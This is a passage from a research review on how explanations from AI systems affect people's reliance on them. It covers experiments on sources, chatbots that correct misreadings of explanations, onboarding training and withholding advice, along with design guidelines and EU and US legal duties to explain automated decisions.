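In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested two cues that concern a particular answer, sources and contradictions. The 308 participants answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them accept both right and wrong answers more often, but they accepted fewer wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

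The contradictory explanations were incoherent, so this is one of the few safeguard trials with explanations known to be wrong. The result fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the advice.

Designers can't rely on explanations to contradict themselves when it would help users. A product would need to look for contradictions and point them out, and the tool doing this would also make mistakes. If it flagged many correct answers, users would learn to distrust good advice or ignore the flags. A company could instead show the arguments for and against each answer, as Palod and colleagues did, but their results were too imprecise to determine whether this helps.

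Sources pose a similar problem, because people may treat a link or quotation as evidence without reading it. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI teammates' explanations and checked which ones predicted that the AI was right and which ones predicted that the players would choose its answer. Explanations that a language model judged to show a good understanding of the question were more likely to come with a right answer. Surface features such as quotations influenced the players more. Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on specific evidence, was among the six best predictors of both outcomes.

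Explanations that cited particular clues from the question also helped teams abandon wrong answers, increasing appropriate switching by about 12%. The players had just heard the question, so they could check these citations immediately. A link to a long web page is a much weaker safeguard. Showing the relevant passage next to the claim would probably help, but this needs testing with passages that don't support the claim as well as with passages that do.

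### Correcting what people read into an explanation

Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who infers more from it than it shows. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI's score for a credit card application. Four of them used one of the explanations, a SHAP feature attribution, to predict what would happen if a feature changed. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values and that the applicant should increase them. But the attribution shows only how the current value affected the current score, and a higher value might make the score worse.

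The researchers then gave people three kinds of explanation side by side, which together contained all the answers. Many stuck with the one they liked best and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that responded to questions with a more suitable explanation also often failed to correct the mistake, because it never told people what was wrong with their original conclusion.

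Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. When a user asks a question, the chatbot works out what the user wants to know and checks a list of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and then shows one that can.

A trial of the Navigator included 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature varied. One group saw the explanation with a short note about what it meant, a second used a chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator. Everyone practised on two applicants, and the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each.

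Participants then took a test without the chatbot. They answered ten questions about two new applicants, and the correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| What people had used | Attributions: answerable questions | Attributions: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
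| Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the Navigator, people did better on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions, so they became more discerning. If they had just said "cannot tell" to everything, they would have done well on the unanswerable questions but failed the answerable ones.

The benefit of the chatbot that only stated limits is more doubtful. For the curves, the paper's overall scores imply that accuracy on answerable questions was about 76% with the note, 72% with this chatbot and 89% with the Navigator. Xuan and colleagues write that both chatbots helped people interpret what the explanation contained, but the drop from 76% to 72% suggests that warnings alone may have made some people too cautious, though it is small enough to be chance. The same calculation doesn't work for the attributions, because the separate scores average about 44% with the note and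 72% with the Navigator, while the paper reports overall scores of 49.3% and 76.0%.

The average session lasted 16.2 minutes with the Navigator and 10.1 with the note, so some of the Navigator's benefit over the note may come from spending longer with the explanations. The limits-only chatbot took almost as long as the Navigator (15.7 minutes), so time doesn't explain the difference between those two. People also found the Navigator more useful.

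This trial used genuine explanations and measured whether people understood them, without requiring anyone to accept or reject the AI's advice. The Navigator's list describes what each method can show in general, so users couldn't tell from it whether a particular explanation was faithful. For example, it could correct someone's misreading of an accurate heat map, but it wouldn't help them recognize an inaccurate one.

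### Teaching people where the AI fails

Designers can also train people before they start working with the AI. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then writes a description of each group, such as "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

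Each group of cases becomes a short lesson. Learners try an example with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description, see how well people and the AI do on such cases, and get a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested the training on two tasks. In the first, which had about 50 people in each group, people said whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light, and the AI drew a box around any light it detected. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, gave an answer and a one-sentence rationale. Some people also saw the recommendations while they worked, with or without the training.

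| | Traffic lights: accuracy | Seconds per photograph | Exam questions: accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 | 52.8% | 30.6 |
| Person with AI, no training | 77.2% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| Person with AI, trained | 82.6% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 29.5 |
| Training and recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 22.9 |

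Training raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = .042 after correction for multiple tests). Trained people also pressed the button to use the AI's answer 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% without training. Mozannar and colleagues don't report these rates separately for right and wrong advice. But people and the AI were about equally accurate, so using the AI more often, without choosing when, would have left accuracy near 79%. Trained people reached 82.6%, so they must have chosen better when to use the AI or got better at finding traffic lights themselves.

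The second explanation is hard to rule out, because the lessons included practice with feedback. Another group got a shorter version of the training, without the written descriptions and with cases selected by a different method. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no training. The researchers take this as a sign that practice alone wasn't enough. But scores after the two kinds of training differed by only 2.2 points, with a margin of error of nearly 4, so the trial doesn't show that the descriptions mattered.

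Training made no difference on the exam questions, possibly because the AI was 20 points better than the people, which left less to gain from knowing when to ignore it. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5's rationales often included statements that it couldn't answer, which may already have warned people. Recommendations without training seemed to lower accuracy by about 5 points and add about 6 seconds per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction (p = .101).

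The experiment did not control whether the boxes and rationales were right, so it tests whether training helps people handle real AI mistakes rather than wrong explanations. The time per case also excludes time spent on the lessons, which would matter for a product someone uses once a year.

#### Showing the AI's record during use

Everyone in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, including people without training, saw a card with the AI's overall accuracy. For traffic lights, the card also gave the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph, which was 90% for those with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. Because everyone saw the card, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

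Gor and colleagues recommend going further and showing people, as they work, where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject. They did not test such a display, but base the recommendation on evidence that players learned something similar by watching. When the two AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. In the in-person tournament, teams also tended to pick the better AI systems, although nobody had told them how good each one was.

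In another part of the game, where AI systems could answer without asking, teams could mute an AI they didn't trust. Eight of the nine teams scored more points on average by muting than they would have by leaving their AI systems on. But teams muted at the best moment only 9% of the time and too late 73% of the time, when the AI might already have lost them points. A display of the AI's record might have helped them act sooner.

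The players could learn because they found out which answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* shows how much such feedback matters.

Across the four experiments in that 2026 paper, people adjusted to the quality of an AI's advice only when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

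Users of everyday assistants rarely find out whether the AI's answers were right, so they can't build up a reliable record of its accuracy themselves. A company can build one by testing the AI on questions with known answers and reporting the results by subject. The record should cover the AI's reasons as well as its answers.

### Keeping the explanation or the advice back

The simplest safeguard against a misleading explanation is to show no explanation. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports that people were most discerning when they saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations led people to rely on the AI more, and much of that increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

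Berger and colleagues propose withholding the advice too. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI first decide independently. If they agree, that decision stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only for the disputed cases.

The researchers tested this on 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. They combined the AI's answers with those of people who had worked alone, then compared the combined answers with the answers of people who had seen the AI's advice. The combined answers were more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

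The gain comes from cases where the person and the AI disagree. Out of 100 typical cases, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21, and the reverse was true in about 13.

| | Cases | Right after ordinary advice | Right after a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
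| **Total** | **34** | **17.5** | **21.0** |

People usually kept their own answer when the AI's advice contradicted it, whether or not the advice was right. They accepted 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, so they distinguished the two poorly (d′ of about 0.4). A second person sides with the AI more often because they have no earlier answer to defend.

The procedure doesn't make people better at spotting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. It was more accurate overall because it was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. It would be a poor choice for an AI that is often wrong.

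It also depends on people who can do the task. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, the accuracy is

pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. If p and q are both 80%, the accuracy is 89.6%, better than either alone. For the fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier, p was 51% and q was 87%, which gives about 70%, so a company would do much better by using the AI's answer directly. In practice, the mistakes are also not fully independent, because people often get the same cases wrong as the AI.

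#### Against advice with explanations

Berger and colleagues also compared the procedure with 16 versions of explained advice, and report that it was more accurate than 11, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. This tally overstates the case for the procedure, because three of the 11 less accurate versions, all on the hotel reviews, showed people highlighted words or examples but not the AI's prediction, so they had no advice to follow.

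In the other eight, the advantage was often small. The researchers counted a win when the procedure had a better than even chance of being over one point more accurate, and several cases barely met that standard. Skin cancer diagnosis by dermatologists was the only one of the eight whose 95% interval for the advantage excluded zero (0.5 to 4.7 points). The procedure probably does at least as well as explained advice when people are competent at the task, but the evidence for a large advantage is weak.

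One of the 16 versions used random heat maps, which were unfaithful by design. The procedure was about as accurate as the advice with these maps. The other 15 versions used ordinary explanations or, in one case, only a statement of the AI's accuracy, so this comparison provides little evidence about how much the procedure protects against wrong explanations.

#### What it costs

The procedure needs a second person to decide in 20% to 49% of cases. The people who saw ordinary advice worked alone, so the procedure used up to 50% more labour. Berger and colleagues did not test whether two people with AI advice would do equally well. They suggest using the most skilled staff as the second decision-makers, so that a senior doctor, for example, would see only the cases on which a junior doctor and the AI disagree.

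None of these datasets comes from a live trial of the procedure. In a real clinic, the second doctor would know that the first doctor and the AI had disagreed, and might treat the case differently for that reason. A live trial should also record how long patients wait for a decision.

The procedure hides the explanation until after the decision, so the explanation can't sway it. This suits organisations that make many yes-or-no decisions and have several people who can make them. But it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot because they don't know the answer, or a student revising for an exam, who needs the reasons as well as the answers.

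## Design guidelines and legal duties, and the evidence behind them

Researchers and standards bodies have published plenty of advice on designing explanations, but the evidence for it varies. They have tested some recommendations with people by comparing a design that follows the advice with one that doesn't. They have inferred others from studies that found a problem but didn't test the proposed fix. The remaining recommendations are expert judgement, based on reasoning and often on invented examples.

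### Advice drawn from the experiments

Spitzer and colleagues draw several recommendations from the building experiment. Explanations should be correct, demand limited mental effort and suit the reader. The AI should warn people when an explanation may be wrong, and it could offer counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have led to a different output. Developers should build in ways to detect wrong explanations. The experiment compared correct explanations with incorrect ones, which bears on the first recommendation, but it did not test the others. No group got an easier text, a warning or a counterfactual.

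The advice about mental effort is based on participants' ratings of how demanding they found the task, but these ratings were only weakly related to their later accuracy. A proper test would give two groups the same reasons at different lengths.

The advice about suiting the reader has a similar basis. People who rated the AI as more useful also described the architectural styles better (p = .068), and Spitzer and colleagues infer that designers should take perceived usefulness into account. But the result is not significant at the usual .05 level, and people who understood the styles could have rated the AI as more useful because they could see that it was right. Designers also can't learn from this result what to change for a person who finds the AI useless.

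For the warnings, Spitzer and colleagues suggest uncertainty scores or designs that make people think before accepting an answer. Trials of these have mostly tested them on doubtful answers rather than doubtful reasons. An assistant can correctly label a building Art Nouveau with high confidence and still give a false reason, so a confidence score for the label would not have helped the art history student. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants also found written explanations of the AI's uncertainty hard to follow, and one called them "very contradictory and confused".

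A counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected applicant that the bank would have approved her loan if her income had been $200 higher. A developer can check this by rerunning the application with the higher income, but the applicant usually can't. A counterfactual also describes how the AI behaves, so a student who learned about architecture from counterfactuals would learn the AI's rule, whether or not it was a good one.

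#### Expertise and tone

Morrison and colleagues advise organisations to match explanations to what their staff already know, and to take wrong explanations into account when training new employees. They infer this from the bird experiment, in which incorrect explanations reduced non-experts' accuracy more than experts'. Nobody in the experiment got an explanation designed for their level, so it doesn't show what a suitable one would look like.

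They also asked all 136 participants when an explanation should sound assertive. Thirty-one said the tone should follow the AI's confidence in its prediction, and 17 said it should depend on how ambiguous the picture was. Only nine mentioned the quality of the explanation. Eight wanted the tone to depend on whether the AI was right, but designers can't arrange this, because a system that could detect its wrong answers could correct them. These answers describe preferences, and tone had no detectable effect on reliance in the same experiment.

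Morrison and colleagues offer designers a measure of how much the correctness of explanations changes people's behaviour. It combines relative AI reliance (adopting right advice) and relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice):

deception = √((change in relative AI reliance)² + (change in relative self-reliance)²).

For experienced birders who saw photographs, relative AI reliance was 0.56 with correct explanations and 0.40 with incorrect ones. Relative self-reliance was 0.29 and 0.57. The measure is therefore

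√(0.16² + 0.28²) = 0.32.

Squaring removes the signs, which hides the fact that correct photographs helped the birders adopt right advice but made them worse at resisting wrong advice. A design team should report the two changes separately, as Morrison and colleagues also do.

Later papers can make the evidence for such advice look stronger than it is. Baer and colleagues say the building experiment showed that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but according to the journal version, the data do not support that hypothesis.

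### Advice from experts and users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the best-known official guidelines, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). Its authors developed them with the help of a public workshop and public comments. The principles apply to systems that someone intends or requires to be explainable:

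- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

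The first principle requires only that a reason exists, so a system can meet it with a reason that is false and unintelligible. Explanation accuracy is what the XAI literature calls faithfulness, and none of the four principles requires the reason to be true of the world. If the student's assistant had really relied on a false idea of Art Nouveau, and had clearly given that idea as its reason, it could have satisfied the first three principles while teaching her something false.

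The knowledge-limits principle covers inputs that are outside a system's subject and inputs that are too unclear to identify. A bird identifier, for example, might get a picture of an apple or a badly blurred photograph of a bird. In both cases it should report the problem instead of naming a species. This also prevents a misleading explanation, because there is no answer to explain.

How much declining to answer helps depends on how well the system's confidence predicts its accuracy. Suppose a system would answer 80 of 100 cases correctly, but declines the 20 in which it is least confident. If it would have got 12 of those wrong, 72 of its remaining 80 answers are right, or 90%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it would have got only about four of the 20 wrong, so its accuracy stays at about 80% and people get 20 fewer answers.

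*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* lists seven faults in explanations and seven harms that can follow, including privacy violations, leaked trade secrets and unfair decisions. Its most useful addition is cherry-picking, which means giving true reasons selectively. In one example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan would have led to approval. The bank knows that the system would also have approved her if she had been a man, but doesn't tell her. The stated reason would pass a faithfulness test, because changing those three things does reverse the refusal. To catch the omission, a tester has to change the applicant's sex and nothing else.

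The paper also warns against explaining too much. A card company that paid one cent to explain each of 100 million daily transactions would spend $1 million a day, mostly on telling customers why it had not suspected fraud. These examples are invented, so they illustrate how harm could happen but are not evidence of how often it does. The paper argues that developers should carry more of the burden, and supports proposals that would require them to disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance.

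One of those authors, Niklas Kühl, also co-wrote the papers on the bird and building experiments, so agreement between these three sets of recommendations is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, two researchers on human-centred AI, use the term "explainability pitfall" for unintended harm from AI explanations, to distinguish it from a dark pattern, which is a design meant to deceive. In their case study, people placed unwarranted trust in explanations made of numbers, whether or not they had a background in AI. Ehsan and Riedl recommend designs that prompt people to reflect on an explanation instead of just accepting it. Their case study is better evidence that the problem exists than that these designs would solve it. Trials of the most similar designs, which made people think before accepting advice, had mixed results.

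In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of Merlin, a bird identification app, wanted explanations to cover why a feature mattered as well as where it was. A heat map that highlights a wing doesn't show what is distinctive about it. Participants often proposed combining several kinds of explanation, and the paper recommends involving users in the design. The study is good evidence of what people want, but people in other experiments have preferred explanations that did not help them.

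*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* proposes showing people opposing explanations, much as a judge hears both sides of a case. This is meant to stop people from treating the AI as an oracle and make them responsible for weighing the arguments. So far, trials of two-sided arguments have been too small, or their results too mixed, to show whether it works.

### Where the advice conflicts

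Keeping explanations short can make them harder to check. "The curved lines show that this is Art Nouveau" takes seconds to read, but a beginner can't tell whether it is true. Adding a labelled photograph and a passage from a reference work would let the beginner check it, but would take longer to read. Phillips and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most readers, while a simple one leaves things out. They accept brevity in an emergency. Forecasters warning people to take action before a tornado don't need to explain how they detected it.

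Experimental evidence suggests that the effort needed to find an error matters more than length. In a small follow-up to their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 31 people hard mazes with an AI that sometimes drew a route through a wall. The route stopped at the wall for 16 of them and turned blue where it crossed the wall for the other 15. The more conspicuous errors reduced over-reliance, and the researchers conclude that people will not follow an AI they know is wrong.

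A designer can rarely copy this directly. Software that can detect a route crossing a wall could simply reject the route. But no software can reliably identify false sentences in a medical rationale, so the designer has to help readers find them. That probably means making fewer claims and putting the evidence beside each one, which would meet both goals. Nobody has tested that combination against a plain short rationale, though.

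Merlin users wanted several explanations at once, which also conflicts with the advice to limit mental effort. When Xuan and colleagues showed people three explanations of a credit score side by side, many kept using their favourite.

Openness can conflict with security. "If your income were higher than $3,000, you would have been approved" is short, checkable and useful to the applicant, but it gives away the bank's threshold. Even without such a statement, someone who can keep resubmitting an application can work the threshold out. If it lies between $0 and $10,000, each attempt halves the range, so ten attempts narrow it to

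$10,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ $10.

This may not matter much for income, and an honest applicant benefits from knowing the target. It matters more in fraud detection, where criminals could use a list of the patterns that triggered an alert to learn what to avoid. A bank could reasonably give full reasons for refusing a loan and much vaguer ones for blocking a payment.

### Duties under European law

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Article 13 requires companies that supply these systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the instructions for use must be correct and clear. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Neither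 article requires the system to give a reason for every output. Trials of disclaimers provide little evidence that a warning about over-reliance is enough to meet the aim of Article 14.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person affected by a decision ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in it and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when a human made the final decision, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use these systems. The article sets no standard of accuracy, though a false explanation would hardly be meaningful. A bank might satisfy the article's wording by describing how much weight a loan officer gave to the AI's score,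 without explaining how the AI arrived at that score.

In 2026, the EU postponed many of these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and, according to the National Law Review, credit assessment. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

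It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A company could therefore argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. Until a court settles this, companies would be safer assuming that people can already use the right.

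The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already goes further for fully automated decisions with significant effects, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the question in case C-203/22, in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check.

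The court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

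The explanation has to describe what the agency actually did, so a plausible but unfaithful reason would not satisfy the ruling. This standard is hard for a black-box AI to meet. The customer can't check whether the agency has met it, so enforcement probably depends on a regulator or court that can examine the system.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower but more explicit duty. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons for refusing credit must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender can't simply say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances too high compared with credit limits.

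The official interpretation of the rule says that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so the applicant may get an accurate reason without understanding it.

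Even a true list depends on the method. For systems that add up points, the interpretation allows lenders to compare an applicant's points with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Here is an invented case:

| | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 45 |

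Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant falls 15 points short on income and 10 on payment history, so income is listed first. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls 10 points short on income and 15 on payment history, so payment history is listed first. Both lists are accurate, but an applicant who acts only on the top reason would work on income after reading the first list and on payment history after reading the second.

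The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rule for many lenders, said in a 2022 circular that an algorithm's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that explanations produced after the decision only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. In a 2023 circular, the bureau added that lenders can't just pick the closest reason from the regulator's sample form if it isn't the real one. Regulation B is binding with or without this guidance. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the status of both circulars before relying on them.

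The table compares what these laws require of an explanation. None of them accepts an explanation merely because it exists.

| Duty | Must it be true? | Must it be understandable? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The instructions must be correct, but the article sets no such rule for individual reasons | Yes, to the organisation using the system |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not stated | The overseer must be able to interpret the output |
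| AI Act, Article 86 | Implied at most | Yes, to the person affected |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Yes | Yes, to the person affected |
| US Regulation B | Yes | Only in part, because the lender need not say how a factor counted |

### Using a model that explains itself

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An interpretable model is one that a person can read directly, such as a points system or a short list of rules. Because its rules are the explanation, the explanation can't differ from what the model did.

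Rudin's main objection to separate explanations is that they must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases misdescribes the system in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

Phillips and colleagues report that researchers disagree about the usual defence of black boxes, which is that they are more accurate than interpretable models. They also report that Rudin thinks interpretable models can often match that accuracy. In Rudin's best-known example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings are secret. Rudin would therefore allow a black box in high-stakes decisions only if its developer can show that no interpretable model is equally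 accurate.

The argument is strong for decisions based on a table of facts, such as most loan applications. A lender that uses a points system can read the reasons for a refusal directly from the points, without first validating a LIME or SHAP explanation.

The argument is much weaker for language. A points system needs a fixed list of features, but a chat assistant has to respond to whatever people type. A developer could give each word a score, which works acceptably for judging whether a review is positive. But adding up word scores gets "not bad" wrong, as the earlier LIME example showed, and it can't produce a written answer. No known interpretable model does what a modern language model does. By Rudin's own test, a black box may then be acceptable, so this objection limits the argument without refuting it.

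Developers can still apply the test to each decision rather than to the whole product. A bank's chat assistant could use a language model to interpret the customer's question and a points system to decide on the loan, then pass on the reasons from the points system. The language model could still garble those reasons, but the bank could catch this by comparing the assistant's explanation with the points.

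People don't necessarily make better decisions when they use an interpretable model. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model, and varied whether they could see how it worked. People who saw a simple, fully visible model were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Kaur and colleagues also observed data scientists misreading interpretable models.

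### Support for each recommendation

| Recommendation | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Make explanations correct | Spitzer and colleagues | Tested with people: helped them predict an AI's output from graphs, but had mixed effects on decisions |
| Limit mental effort | Spitzer and colleagues | Inferred from a weak link between effort ratings and accuracy |
| Fit explanations to the user | Spitzer and colleagues; Morrison and colleagues | Inferred from differences between users; nobody tried tailored explanations |
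| Warn of doubtful explanations | Spitzer and colleagues | Inferred; most trials tested warnings about answers |
| Offer counterfactuals | Spitzer and colleagues | Expert judgement |
| Build in detection of wrong explanations | Spitzer and colleagues | Expert judgement; tests exist, but their benefit to users is unmeasured |
| Match the tone to the AI's confidence | Participants in Morrison and colleagues' experiment | Inferred from preferences; tone had no detectable effect |
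| Report faithfully how the system decided | Phillips and colleagues | Expert judgement for decisions; tested with people only for predicting the AI |
| Decline to answer beyond the system's limits | Phillips and colleagues | Expert judgement |
| Disclose the risks of explanations to regulators | *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* | Expert judgement |
| Prompt people to reflect | Ehsan and Riedl | Tested with people in similar forms, with mixed results |
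| Say why a feature matters, and combine explanations | *Help Me Help the AI* | Inferred from what users asked for |
| Show opposing explanations | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* | Tested with people, inconclusively |
| Make errors easy to see | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Tested with people: reduced over-reliance in mazes |
| Use an interpretable model for high-stakes decisions | Rudin | Strong technical argument; tested with people, with mixed results |
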